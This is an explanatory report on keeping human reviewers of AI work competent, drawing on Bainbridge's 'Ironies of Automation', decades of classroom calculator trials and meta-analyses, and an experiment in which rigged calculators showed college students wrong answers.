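# Keeping human overseers competent when AI does the routine work: what the record on calculators shows

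## What an overseer has to be able to do, and why calculators are a useful comparison

Human oversight of AI means that a person judges whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable, and stops or corrects it if not. That person, called an overseer or reviewer, might be a programmer reading code that an AI system wrote, a doctor weighing a diagnosis that software suggested, or an office worker approving the next step of an AI agent (a system that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps). Most of today's overseers learned the skills they need by doing the work themselves. AI now does much of that work, so people may get less of the practice that builds those skills. People had a similar, smaller worry about school calculators about half a century ago, and researchers ran controlled trials on calculators for decades.

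### The overseer's job at the end of 2026

The change is easiest to count in software. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now mostly direct and review, and that one employee had written no code for about five months. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that Google puts the AI-written share of its new code at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, and that its developers review that code afterwards.

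Outside the AI companies, too, labour is moving from writing code to reviewing it. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports estimates by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who followed 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. They estimate that after a firm adopted coding agents, the labour it spent on writing code fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. Reported bugs did not increase, so the reviewers seem to have been doing their job. But 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, and until recently people got to know code largely by working on it.

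Woodruff concedes that those firms may be better run than most, since they pay for software that monitors their own engineering. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

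An overseer has to judge work in progress as well as finished work. An agent often stops in the middle of a task to ask its user for permission, and the user then has to judge that step as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the plan, the steps already taken and what could go wrong next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how, after many such requests, users tend to develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work.

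### Bainbridge's argument

The problem is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of the human operator as slow and unreliable automates every task he can specify. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

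Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill kept up by practice. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes a few well-judged adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Because this skill fades without use, an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. By the time the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Automation therefore leaves the operator with the rare, hard cases and removes the routine work that was practice for them.

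Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and according to Bainbridge they come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She concluded that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Someone who takes over suddenly also lacks a sense of the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. One of the Anthropic employees describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

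Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking the operator to monitor the system. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Automatic alarms can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, no person can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered worse than the computer's. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on human training.

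*Ironies of Automation* is a short, mostly theoretical paper with few measurements. The operator studies behind it compared experienced people with inexperienced ones, and Bainbridge took it as known that disuse turns an expert back into a novice. She also noted that operators get plenty of practice in their ordinary work where alarms are frequent, so the danger of losing skill is greatest when the machine is nearly always right.

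Gan and Gan have since added a reason why organisations might knowingly let the skill decline. While an automated checker works well, an extra unit of human skill catches few extra errors, so a manager who weighs costs will pay for less of it. In their worked illustration, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker runs and 21.5% when it fails. An organisation with a poorer checker catches 86.8% while the checker runs, but it has kept its people in practice and still catches 75.0% when the checker fails. These figures come from a model with chosen inputs, so they show that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is. An organisation's reserve is the unaided checking skill it still has when its automated checks fail.

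### The parts of checking

Checking takes more than one ability. Suppose a shop sells cable at £6.20 a metre and a customer wants 48 metres. The shop assistant means to key in 6.2 × 48 but misses the decimal point, so the calculator correctly multiplies 62 by 48 and displays 2,976. The right answer is 297.6.

One way to catch this is to redo the multiplication on paper. 62 × 40 is 2,480 and 62 × 8 is 496, which add up to 2,976, and putting the decimal point back gives 297.6. This shows whether the answer is right, but it requires fluency in the procedure and is slow, and people bought calculators to avoid doing it.

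Estimation is much quicker. Since 6 × 50 is 300, a display of 2,976 is about ten times too big. Anyone who knows the small multiplication tables and can round a number can do this, even if they have forgotten long multiplication. But the check is coarse. If the assistant had swapped two digits when copying down the right answer, writing 279.6, it would be close enough to 300 to pass.

Someone who understands the concept of multiplication would catch the swapped digits without working out the exact answer. Multiplying 48 by 6.2 must give more than multiplying it by 6, and 6 × 48 is 288, so 279.6 is impossible.

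An overseer also has to check the choice of method. If the customer had asked how many 6.2-metre lengths the shop could cut from a 48-metre drum, the assistant should have divided, and the answer would be seven, with some cable left over. Multiplying would give 297.6, and repeating the multiplication would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

The assistant may be able to do all this and still read out £2,976 to the customer. A person also has to be ready to doubt the figure and stop to look at it. That readiness is partly a habit and partly depends on how much the person trusts the machine.

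Finally, knowing that an answer is wrong is different from finding the fault. The digits 2976 are correct for 6.2 × 48, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. A display of 54.2 would suggest that the plus key was pressed, since 6.2 + 48 is 54.2. Someone who can find the fault can repair it and guess which of the morning's other sums contain the same slip, while someone who can only reject the answer has to start again or ask somebody else.

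A person can have some of these abilities without the others, so a tool could weaken one without affecting the rest. Losing long multiplication matters less if people can still estimate, but more if they learn to estimate by doing long multiplication or need experience doing the procedure to find faults.

Reviewers of AI work also use quick checks, some of which are less reliable than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Other users took fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy. Estimating 6 × 50 is a useful check because a person can do it without the calculator. An agent's plan and prose, however, come from the system under review, so they are poor evidence of whether it has made a mistake.

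### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and not using it

Production skill is the ability to do a task oneself, such as long division or writing code. Checking skill is the ability to tell whether a finished piece of work is right, and where it is wrong. The distinction can apply well beyond arithmetic. Gan and Gan point to a study that sorted 19,265 task descriptions from an American database of occupations by whether the worker produces a first version or judges one. The two skills overlap but are not the same. The shop assistant can check by estimation without being able to multiply on paper, and someone who does sums quickly and accurately may never double-check a calculator's display. The hardest question about overseers is how much production skill a good checker needs, because AI takes away production first.

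Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use, as when an accountant who could once do long division no longer can. Never-skilling is never learning a skill because a tool did the work during the learning years, which can happen with long division if a pupil has always had a calculator. *AI In Dental Education* takes both terms from an article in *Nature Medicine*, along with "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up faulty reasoning by accepting a machine's mistakes.

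Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence. Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after a tool arrives. To detect never-skilling, they need a second group that learned without the tool, because there is no earlier skill to compare with. Trials on pupils who are still learning therefore bear mainly on never-skilling, while studies of practising doctors and pilots bear on deskilling. Never-skilling may also extend beyond the task itself. Cottingham (2026) describes a research team's work suggesting that medical students who lean on AI may fail to learn clinical reasoning, or when to trust an output and when to verify it, and may stop monitoring their own thinking.

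Automation bias, unlike deskilling, means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing a problem it failed to flag, because one defers to it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) separates errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where bad advice displaces a correct judgement. The clinician's skill may be fully intact in both cases. Practising the underlying task is the obvious remedy for deskilling, but it may do little for automation bias, which also affects experts. Gan and Gan cite research in which training and instructions did not prevent it.

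### How researchers measure what a tool does to skill

Most studies of a learning tool compare a group that had it with a group that did not, and what the comparison shows depends heavily on whether the final test allows the tool. A test without the tool measures what people can do unaided after learning or working with it, and writers on calculators call these results "maintenance" effects. They call results on tests that allow the tool "extension" effects. A good result with the tool is little evidence of what a person has learned. One reason, according to Greengrass, is that the effort that makes learning slow can also make it last, so an aid that removes the effort may improve performance today but weaken it next year.

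Researchers compare trials that used different tests by converting the results into effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores, usually the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. Suppose pupils taught with calculators average 62 marks on a paper-and-pencil test, pupils taught without them average 60, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is (62 − 60) / 10, or +0.2. A positive figure means the group with the tool did better, and a negative one means it did worse. If the marks follow a bell curve, +0.2 puts the average calculator pupil ahead of about 58% of the other group, which is a small advantage. An effect size can also be near zero because gains among some pupils cancel out losses among others, and it covers only the skills tested.

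Neither kind of test recreates the overseer's hardest situation, when people are relying on the tool and it is wrong. To test that, researchers plant known errors in otherwise verified work and see whether reviewers find them. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Both are necessary, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. A measure called d′ combines the two. Planted errors also help to distinguish automation bias from lost skill. A reviewer who does well without the tool but misses the planted errors is probably deferring to it, while one who does badly on both may no longer have the skill.

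### Why calculators

Calculators are worth studying because almost everybody came to use them and researchers have run controlled trials since about 1970, some of which tested the same pupils with and without a calculator. No AI system has a comparable record yet. People already cite calculators as reassurance about AI. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) says the early fears about pupils' basic mathematics were unfounded because schools adapted and protected the core skills, but it also reports concerns that the analogy is imperfect, since AI reaches into judgement and interpretation. Even if the results for long division were reassuring, somebody would still have to argue that they carry over to people who review code, diagnoses or the actions of an AI agent.

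## Classroom trials of calculators, 1969 to 2000

Between 1969 and 2000, researchers ran about 130 trials of calculators in school mathematics lessons to find out whether pupils who used them could still do arithmetic on paper. Pupils who had learned with calculators generally scored about the same on paper-and-pencil tests as those who had not, or slightly better, although one large review found a loss among nine- and ten-year-olds. However, most of the pupils who used calculators were also learning arithmetic by hand, and researchers rarely checked whether the skill lasted or whether pupils could estimate.

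### How a trial worked

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) describes the usual design. Researchers had existing classes taught by equivalent methods, but only some of the classes had calculators. Both groups then took a test. A test straight after the lessons measured what pupils had learned, a test some weeks later measured what they had retained, and a test on a different part of mathematics measured transfer. Some researchers let the calculator group use calculators on the test, and others did not.

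*Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities* is a typical example. Six sixth-grade classes, with 175 pupils aged about eleven or twelve, studied decimals and the metric system. In each of two schools, two classes used calculators and one used only pencil and paper. All six classes covered the same content in lessons of 30 to 50 minutes a day for 25 days. Pupils took tests before the lessons, after them, and again later.

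A single trial of this kind says little about small effects. For groups of n₁ and n₂ pupils, the sampling variance of an effect size g is roughly

v = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + g² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

Suppose a trial with 25 pupils in each group finds an effect of +0.2. The variance of this estimate is about 0.08, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the result reasonably well) of about −0.36 to +0.76. The calculators might therefore have done some harm or a great deal of good.

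Early reviewers summarised these trials poorly because they counted each result as one vote. Barton, in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students*, reports such a count by Marilyn Suydam, who ran a calculator information centre at Ohio State University. Suydam's 75 studies yielded about 95 comparisons. The calculator group did significantly better in 43 and significantly worse in five, and there was no significant difference in the other 47. The count favours calculators, but it gives a trial of two classes as much weight as a trial of twenty. It also treats "no significant difference" as a finding of no effect, when the trial may have been too small to detect one.

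A meta-analysis instead averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise trials. The reviewer then tests whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the reviewer looks for a factor that explains the differences, such as the pupils' age or ability. If there is none, the average describes only those studies and is not a good estimate of any general effect. Ellington calls such averages "descriptive".

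### The first two meta-analyses

Ray Hembree's doctoral dissertation at the University of Tennessee, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), pooled 529 effect sizes from 79 reports dated 1969 to 1982. Hembree and his adviser, Donald Dessart, published the results as a journal article in 1986. The 79 reports, most of them also dissertations, covered Grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages eight to fifteen) best and had little on younger children. Pupils mostly used the calculators to work out answers, do drills and check their written work.

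On tests taken without calculators, pupils of average ability who had used them did better at both computation and problem solving than those who had not, in every grade except Grade 4. Pupils of high and low ability neither gained nor lost. Calculators made no significant difference to pupils' grasp of concepts. On tests taken with calculators, pupils of low and average ability gained in both computation and problem solving, while high-ability pupils gained only in problem solving. Hembree and Dessart added nine more studies in 1992, which did not change the conclusions.

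Brian Smith's dissertation at Texas A&M University (1997) covered 24 studies from 1984 to 1995. Smith found gains in computation, problem solving and concepts, and no harm to paper-and-pencil skill. But Smith had only 54 effect sizes, about a tenth of Hembree's number. The result for concepts, which contradicted Hembree's, came from nine of them. Smith also left out several important studies from those years, which Ellington later found.

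### Ellington's results

For her dissertation, also under Dessart, Ellington aimed to include every study she could find from 1983 to June 2000. She pooled 53 studies and calculated 307 effect sizes. The 2003 journal version covered 54 studies. In it, she described the results of tests without calculators as mixed, but concluded that calculators had not hindered the development of pupils' skills.

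The figures below come from the dissertation. A positive number means that the calculator group did better.

| Skill and pupils | Test without the calculator | Number of results | Test with the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability pupils | +0.30 | 7 | +0.51 |
| Computation, mixed classes | +0.08 (not significant) | 17 | +0.32 (includes a few high-ability results) |
| Computation, high-ability pupils | −0.31 (descriptive only) | 10 | no separate figure |
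| Computation, after graphing calculators | −0.27 | 4 | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Concepts | +0.06 (not significant) | 16 | +0.16 in mixed classes, +0.38 for high-ability pupils |
| Problem solving | +0.12 | 20 | +0.20 in Grades 6 to 12, mixed and high ability |
| Choosing a suitable method for a problem | +0.08 (not significant) | 6 | +0.18 |

*Effect sizes in Ellington. The number of results applies to tests without the calculator, after Ellington removed outliers.*

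The figure for mixed classes is probably the most useful for judging how calculators affect hand computation. It comes from 17 reasonably consistent results, and its confidence interval runs from −0.01 to +0.18. If that interval is right, calculators did the average class almost no harm and may have helped a little.

I would trust the gain for low-ability pupils less.

Ellington removed one result of −1.09 from that group as an outlier, and the remaining seven ranged from −0.88 to +0.59. Their unweighted average is only about +0.07, so the +0.30 comes largely from the bigger trials. Hembree, with more studies, had found no gain for low-ability pupils on tests without a calculator.

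The results for high-ability pupils varied even more, from −1.33 to +0.54. No feature of the studies explained the spread, so −0.31 is only descriptive. Ellington accepted that calculators might have held back these pupils' paper-and-pencil skills. Good students may lose more when a machine takes over practice they would have used well, but ten results that vary this much are not enough to establish that.

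The loss after graphing calculators, which can plot equations as well as do arithmetic, is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.01. Ellington also calculated each result's fail-safe N, the number of additional studies finding no effect that would make the result non-significant. It was two for this loss, eleven for the gain in problem solving, and ten for the gain in computation among low-ability students.

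Barton later compiled 52 studies of graphing calculators and algebra software in high schools and colleges. Of these, 28 measured procedural skill and produced 51 results. Nine results favoured the technology group, nine favoured the comparison group and 33 showed no significant difference. A vote count like this ignores the size of the effects, but the even split is some evidence against a general loss as large as the one Ellington found.

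Ellington concluded that pupils of all ability levels keep their paper-and-pencil skills with all types of calculator. This is a fair summary for mixed classes using ordinary calculators, but it overstates the evidence on computation, where her averages were negative for high-ability pupils and for pupils who had used graphing calculators. With graphing calculators, the loss was confined to computation. Her average was +0.18 for basic skills as a whole and close to zero for concepts.

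### Why scores with the calculator are higher

Almost every effect size in the last column of the table is higher than its counterpart for tests without the calculator. This is hardly surprising for computation, because these effect sizes compare pupils who used a calculator during the test with pupils who worked by hand. A pupil who has never learned long multiplication can still key in 6.2 × 48 and get the mark.

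When pupils do better with a tool, a teacher who sees only those scores can miss that they do worse without it. After lessons with graphing calculators, pupils were behind on computation by 0.27 when they worked unaided, but slightly ahead when they had the calculator. Barton reports a similar pattern in a 1997 meta-analysis of college mathematics by King, which covered 30 studies of computers and graphing calculators. Students taught with the technology did significantly better on procedures than the comparison group when they could use it in the test, and worse, though not significantly, when they couldn't.

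Assisted scores do carry some information. Pupils with a calculator must still decide whether to multiply or divide, so the gain of 0.18 in choosing a method cannot come from the machine's arithmetic alone. Perhaps pupils had more attention left for the problem when they didn't have to do the arithmetic. But the corresponding gain without the calculator was only 0.08 and not significant, so it is unclear how much of the improvement pupils kept when they worked without it.

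Ellington recommended letting pupils use calculators in tests as well as lessons, at least for problem solving and concepts in middle and high school. That makes sense if the aim is to teach people to solve problems with the tools they will have. But an overseer has to notice when the tool is wrong, so pupils' scores without a calculator are more relevant to oversight.

### The loss in Grade 4

Hembree made an exception for American fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, concluding that sustained calculator use in that grade "appears to damage students' basic skills". Barton describes the difference as slight, and Barton's breakdown shows it only among pupils of average ability. Those who had used calculators did slightly worse at computation than those who had not, but better at problem solving. Calculators had no apparent effect on either skill among pupils of high or low ability.

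The most likely explanation is timing. American schools at the time usually introduced multiplication in the second and third grades and expected pupils to master all the multiplication facts in the fourth. Regular calculator use in that year would take away practice just when pupils most needed it, which would be a case of never-skilling. Using a calculator a few years later would do less harm because pupils would already have memorized the facts. Other evidence also shows that the order in which pupils meet hand practice and calculators matters.

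Hembree's fourth-grade result could also be due to chance, because he compared many grades, three levels of ability and several skills, and that many comparisons should be expected to produce an odd result somewhere. Smith found no significant difference in overall achievement in Grade 4 and no significant gain in Grades 5 and 6. In Ellington's mixed classes from kindergarten to Grade 5, the effect on basic skills without the calculator was +0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.16. Neither result rules out a loss in fourth-grade computation, because Smith's figure combined different kinds of achievement and Ellington's combined six years of schooling.

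Hembree and Dessart concluded from it in 1992 that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times". Ellington also advised against relying on them from kindergarten to Grade 2, and would have limited them to experiment and recreation in those grades. She had very little evidence on young children, however. Kindergarten and Grade 1 each appeared in only one of her studies and Grade 2 in none, while nearly 70% of the studies included at least one of Grades 8 to 12. Hembree's older collection of studies is therefore better evidence on what happens when small children use calculators while learning arithmetic, and it is also the one that showed a problem.

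### Retention, transfer and estimation

Only three of Ellington's 53 studies tested pupils again after a planned delay, which ranged from two to twelve weeks. They gave four effect sizes for basic skills without the calculator: −0.23, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.10. The pooled mean was −0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to +0.11, so the result is not significant and is consistent with a modest loss, no effect or a small gain. Still, all four effect sizes were negative. An organisation that wants its reviewers to stay competent needs to know what happens over years, and results after twelve weeks or less are a poor guide to that.

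There was even less evidence on transfer. Ellington found only three effect sizes, all from tests that allowed calculators, and did not analyse them. The trials therefore do not show whether pupils who learn one topic with a calculator can apply it unaided in another.

The largest gap for this report is estimation. None of Ellington's studies reported on it, and Hembree had found a positive effect that was not significant. The trials therefore measured students' ability to redo a sum, which is the slow way to check a calculator, far better than their ability to check it quickly by estimating.

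Ellington describes Rabe's 1981 review of 26 documents, in which teachers reported that pupils with calculators were more likely to ask whether an answer was reasonable before moving on. Suydam thought that schools could use calculators to introduce estimation earlier. If this happened in some classrooms, calculators may have encouraged checking. But teachers' impressions are weak evidence, since a teacher who welcomes calculators may also tell pupils to check their answers. Ellington did not analyse whether pupils noticed wrong answers on the calculator.

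### How far to trust the trials

Many of the trials were short. Just over 40% of Ellington's studies lasted 30 school days (six weeks) or less, and seven had no calculator lessons and consisted only of an exam. Children take years to become fluent at arithmetic, so six weeks with a calculator may be too short to help or harm their skills much.

A few projects ran much longer, and the longest treatment in Ellington's collection lasted 650 school days. In Britain, the Calculator-Aware Number project ran from 1985 to 1989, and Cambridge Mathematics (2017) reports that it had no clear overall long-term effect on pupils' results. This is evidence against calculators causing a large delayed harm, at least in a project that planned its teaching around them.

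Another complaint is that much of the evidence comes from students' dissertations. Of Ellington's 53 studies, 34 were doctoral dissertations and only eight were journal articles. She rejected none for a flawed design. The studies averaged about 2.1 on her quality scale, which went up to 3. Leaving out the dissertations might have made the review more biased, because journals tend to prefer studies with significant results, whereas a doctoral student has to write up the trial whatever it finds.

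The pooled confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Schools assigned whole classes to use calculators or not, but the variance formula counts pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Pupils in a class share a teacher, and a good teacher can raise all their scores together. Unless a study allowed for this, the formula overstates the certainty of its result. Wider intervals could make the barely significant results non-significant, including the loss after graphing calculators and the gain in problem solving, whose interval starts at +0.01.

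The US National Mathematics Advisory Panel applied stricter standards of evidence in its 2008 report, *Foundations for Success*. Only 11 studies met them, and only one of those was less than 20 years old. The panel found that calculators had limited or no impact on calculation, problem solving or concepts over periods of up to a year. It warned that pupils would become less fluent in computation if calculators stopped them from learning to recall number facts automatically, and it called for better research on long-term effects. The panel and Ellington agree that the trials do not show a general loss of skill. They differ over the gains, which mostly disappear under the stricter standards.

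Organisations with an interest in calculators have been more enthusiastic. *Calculator Use*, a brief from the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), covers nearly 200 studies and concludes that calculators improve understanding without harming skill or procedural proficiency. The council has encouraged calculators in classrooms since 1974. *Learning Gains from Teaching with Graphing Calculators*, from the calculator maker Texas Instruments, cites a meta-analysis of "54 high-quality studies" as evidence of gains from graphing calculators. That number matches Ellington's journal version. But fewer than half of the studies in her dissertation used graphing calculators, and the clearest gains came on tests that pupils took with a calculator.

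The main limitation is that pupils in these trials went on learning arithmetic in the ordinary way. Hembree's finding of improved skill applied to calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction", and Ellington's main results also come from traditional lessons with a calculator added. Calculators were in almost every home within a few years of 1974, but schools adopted them more slowly. In a survey Suydam reported in 1982, fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and fewer than 36% of high school teachers let pupils use them in mathematics lessons. A child in a trial from those years had probably done years of hand arithmetic beforehand and went back to it afterwards. This is less likely for the later trials, since graphing calculators were standard in high schools by the end of the century.

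Some researchers rewrote the lessons around the calculator. By 1982 Suydam had found 33 studies of special calculator materials, none of which showed harm to achievement. Ellington found three later effect sizes for computation without the calculator after such lessons, ranging from −0.05 to +0.99. These results are encouraging, but the materials changed along with the tool, so it is unclear which made the difference. The classroom trials also did not test what happens when students stop practicing by hand altogether, which is closer to the position of a programmer who has written no code for five months.

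## Students given calculators that showed wrong answers

The classroom trials mostly tested whether pupils could do a sum themselves, not whether they would notice a wrong answer on a calculator. Researchers can test noticing directly by rigging a calculator to show wrong answers. In the largest experiment of this kind, most college students accepted answers that were 15% too high, and many accepted answers more than double the right one. Students who knew more mathematics noticed more of the errors. The experiment does not prove that calculators made students less observant, because it had no comparison group of people who grew up without them.

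### How the experiment worked

*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports three studies with a total of 482 undergraduates at two American universities. The researchers told the students they were helping to test a tutoring program. The students answered questions on a computer with no time limit, and a four-function calculator appeared on the screen for one set of problems. Using it was optional, but only three students never used it.

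The calculator worked properly on the first two problems, so that students could get used to it, but gave wrong answers on the third and fifth. In Study 1, the software added 15% to the answer and rounded the result. The third problem was 1,994 minus 1,942. Half the students saw only the numbers, while the other half had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. A student who entered the problem correctly saw 60 instead of 52. The fifth problem was 6,766 divided by 12, or, in the word version, the cost of one credit hour for a student who had paid $6,766 for twelve. The calculator displayed 648 instead of 563.83.

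A quick check would catch either error. Since 4 − 2 is 2, the answer to 1,994 − 1,942 must end in 2. And since 12 × 600 is 7,200, the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12 must be less than 600.

LaCour and colleagues counted a student as suspicious on a problem if, after seeing the wrong answer, the student either entered the correct one instead or typed the whole problem into the calculator at least twice. The calculator gave the same wrong answer each time, so the counts include students who retyped the subtraction, saw 60 again and accepted it. The counts therefore probably overstate how many students ended up with the right answer. They also leave out students who had doubts but did nothing about them. At the end of the session, students could give general feedback, and the researchers noted who reported a problem with the calculator. They did not ask about the calculator directly, so some students may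 have had doubts and not mentioned them.

In Study 1, half of the 240 students had a calculator that worked properly throughout. Of those 120, only two retyped the subtraction and none retyped the division. Retyping was therefore mostly a reaction to a wrong answer, and hardly any of these students double-checked the calculator out of habit. The problems were easy enough with a working calculator, as 117 of the 120 got the subtraction right and 104 the division.

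### How many students noticed

| Problem | Right answer | Study 1 (15% too high) | Study 2 (120% too high) | Study 3 (120% too high, with a prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 (wrong sign) | 63 | not included | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (3 added) | 0.45 | not included | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
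| Reported doubts at the end | | 4 of 120 (3%) | 47 of 120 (39%) | 54 of 122 (44%) |

*Students who showed suspicion in LaCour and colleagues' three studies. The counts for each problem cover only students who used the calculator on it, and those for Study 1 leave out the group with a working calculator.*

Few students in Study 1 noticed anything wrong, so LaCour and colleagues looked for an error more people would catch. In pilot tests with 61 people, they tried answers that were 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% too high. Only the 120% errors made a substantial difference, so they used that level for the other two studies. The calculator now gave the grandmother's age as 114 and the cost of a credit hour as about $1,240.

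Even then, 34 of the 87 students who used the calculator for the subtraction in Study 2 showed no suspicion of its answer, 114. On the division, 94 of 110 showed no suspicion of 1,240. Dividing 6,766 by ten gives about 677, so dividing it by twelve cannot give 1,240, but this check helps only students who think to make it.

The published percentages for these two problems in Study 3 do not match the counts. The paper gives 52% for the subtraction and 38% for the division, but the counts give 55% and 30%. The 38% may be a copying error, since it is the correct percentage for 0.5 × 0.9 in the same study. The subtraction figure seems to have reached the press. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47% of students did not question 114, but the counts give 39% in Study 2 and 45% in Study 3.

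Studies 2 and 3 also included two problems on which the wrong answer broke a basic rule of arithmetic. For −9 × −7 the calculator displayed −63, although the product of two negative numbers is positive. For 0.5 × 0.9 it displayed 3.45, although half of a number smaller than 1 must be smaller than 1. LaCour and colleagues expected students to notice these errors more easily than answers that were only the wrong size, but overall they did not. The share of students who doubted −63 fell from 58% to 39% between two studies that differed only in the prize, so any single percentage in the table is a rough guide.

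Many students may have had no quick way to check decimal answers. Hanson and Hogan (2000), in *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, asked 77 students to estimate answers to problems that appeared only briefly. Most could estimate the sum or difference of two whole numbers, but they did badly at multiplying and dividing decimals. They were better at working out exact answers than at estimating them. The difference between whole numbers and decimals fits Study 2, in which students were much more likely to doubt the answer to the whole-number subtraction than the answer to 0.5 × 0.9.

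The calculator worked properly on one further problem, −5.25². By convention, only 5.25 is squared and the minus sign is applied afterwards, so the answer is −27.5625. Only seven of 120 students in Study 2 and nine of 122 in Study 3 got this right. Most of the rest typed 5.25 × 5.25 and gave a positive answer because they thought the two minus signs would cancel. Others typed −5.25 × −5.25. The calculator multiplied correctly in both cases so, as in the cable-drum example, retyping the calculation would not have revealed the mistake.

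### What helped and what did not

The students also took a 28-question test of numeracy, meaning how well they understood numbers and how easily they could use them. It covered risk and probability, decimals and fractions, algebra, graphs, proportion and estimation. In all three studies, students with higher scores were more likely to show suspicion on the subtraction and division problems.

LaCour and colleagues measured this with a logistic model, in which each extra question a student got right on the numeracy test multiplied the odds of suspicion by about 1.22 in Study 1, 1.13 in Study 2 and 1.27 in Study 3. The standard deviation of the scores was about 4.5 questions, so a student one standard deviation above average had between 1.7 and 2.9 times the average student's odds of being suspicious. If the average student had a 20% chance of doubting an answer (odds of one to four), the better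 student's chance would be about 38%, using the Study 1 figure. Numeracy made a real difference, but a student well above average would still have let most of the 15% errors through.

Numeracy did not predict who used the calculator. More numerate students seem to have looked at its answers more critically, rather than avoiding its errors by doing easy sums in their heads.

Putting the problem in a familiar setting also helped, but only when the errors were large. In Study 1, students who read about the grandmother or the tuition fees were not significantly more suspicious than those who saw bare numbers. In Study 2, their odds of being suspicious were about eight times as high as those of students who saw bare numbers. The effect was also significant in Study 3, but the estimate of more than a hundred times is too extreme to take literally.

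The researchers then compared all three studies and found that students who saw bare numbers were not significantly more suspicious when the error was 120% than when it was 15%. Larger errors raised more suspicion only when the problem had a familiar setting. This makes sense, because many people have a grandmother of 60 but hardly anyone lives to 114. Knowing about the world can apparently make up for not estimating the answer, if the error is large enough to conflict with that knowledge. However, only two of the rigged problems appeared both as bare numbers and in a familiar setting, so it is unclear how far this result applies to other problems.

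LaCour and colleagues also made the calculator take four seconds to display an answer for half the students in Study 1, hoping these students would estimate the answer while they waited. The delay had no significant effect on suspicion or on how often students used the calculator. But the estimated effect on suspicion is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from reducing the odds to about a sixth to more than doubling them. The students could also take as long as they liked, whereas in an earlier experiment where a delay did change people's use of a calculator, their pay depended on how fast they worked.

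In Study 3 the researchers tested whether students were missing errors because they did not care. They offered $5 gift cards to 12 students, to be picked at random from the top 15% of performers. Students in Study 3 averaged 16.6 questions right on the numeracy test, compared with 14.4 in the earlier studies, but they were not significantly more suspicious than the students in Study 2. LaCour and colleagues concluded that a lack of motivation did not explain their results.

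This is a fairly weak test of motivation. The prize was small, and the researchers compared separate studies instead of randomly assigning students to a prize or no prize. Wanting the right answer is also no reason to doubt a calculator. Students who care about the answer may rely on the calculator more, because they have always found calculators accurate. To get people to look for errors, an employer would probably have to tell them that some exist and reward them for finding them.

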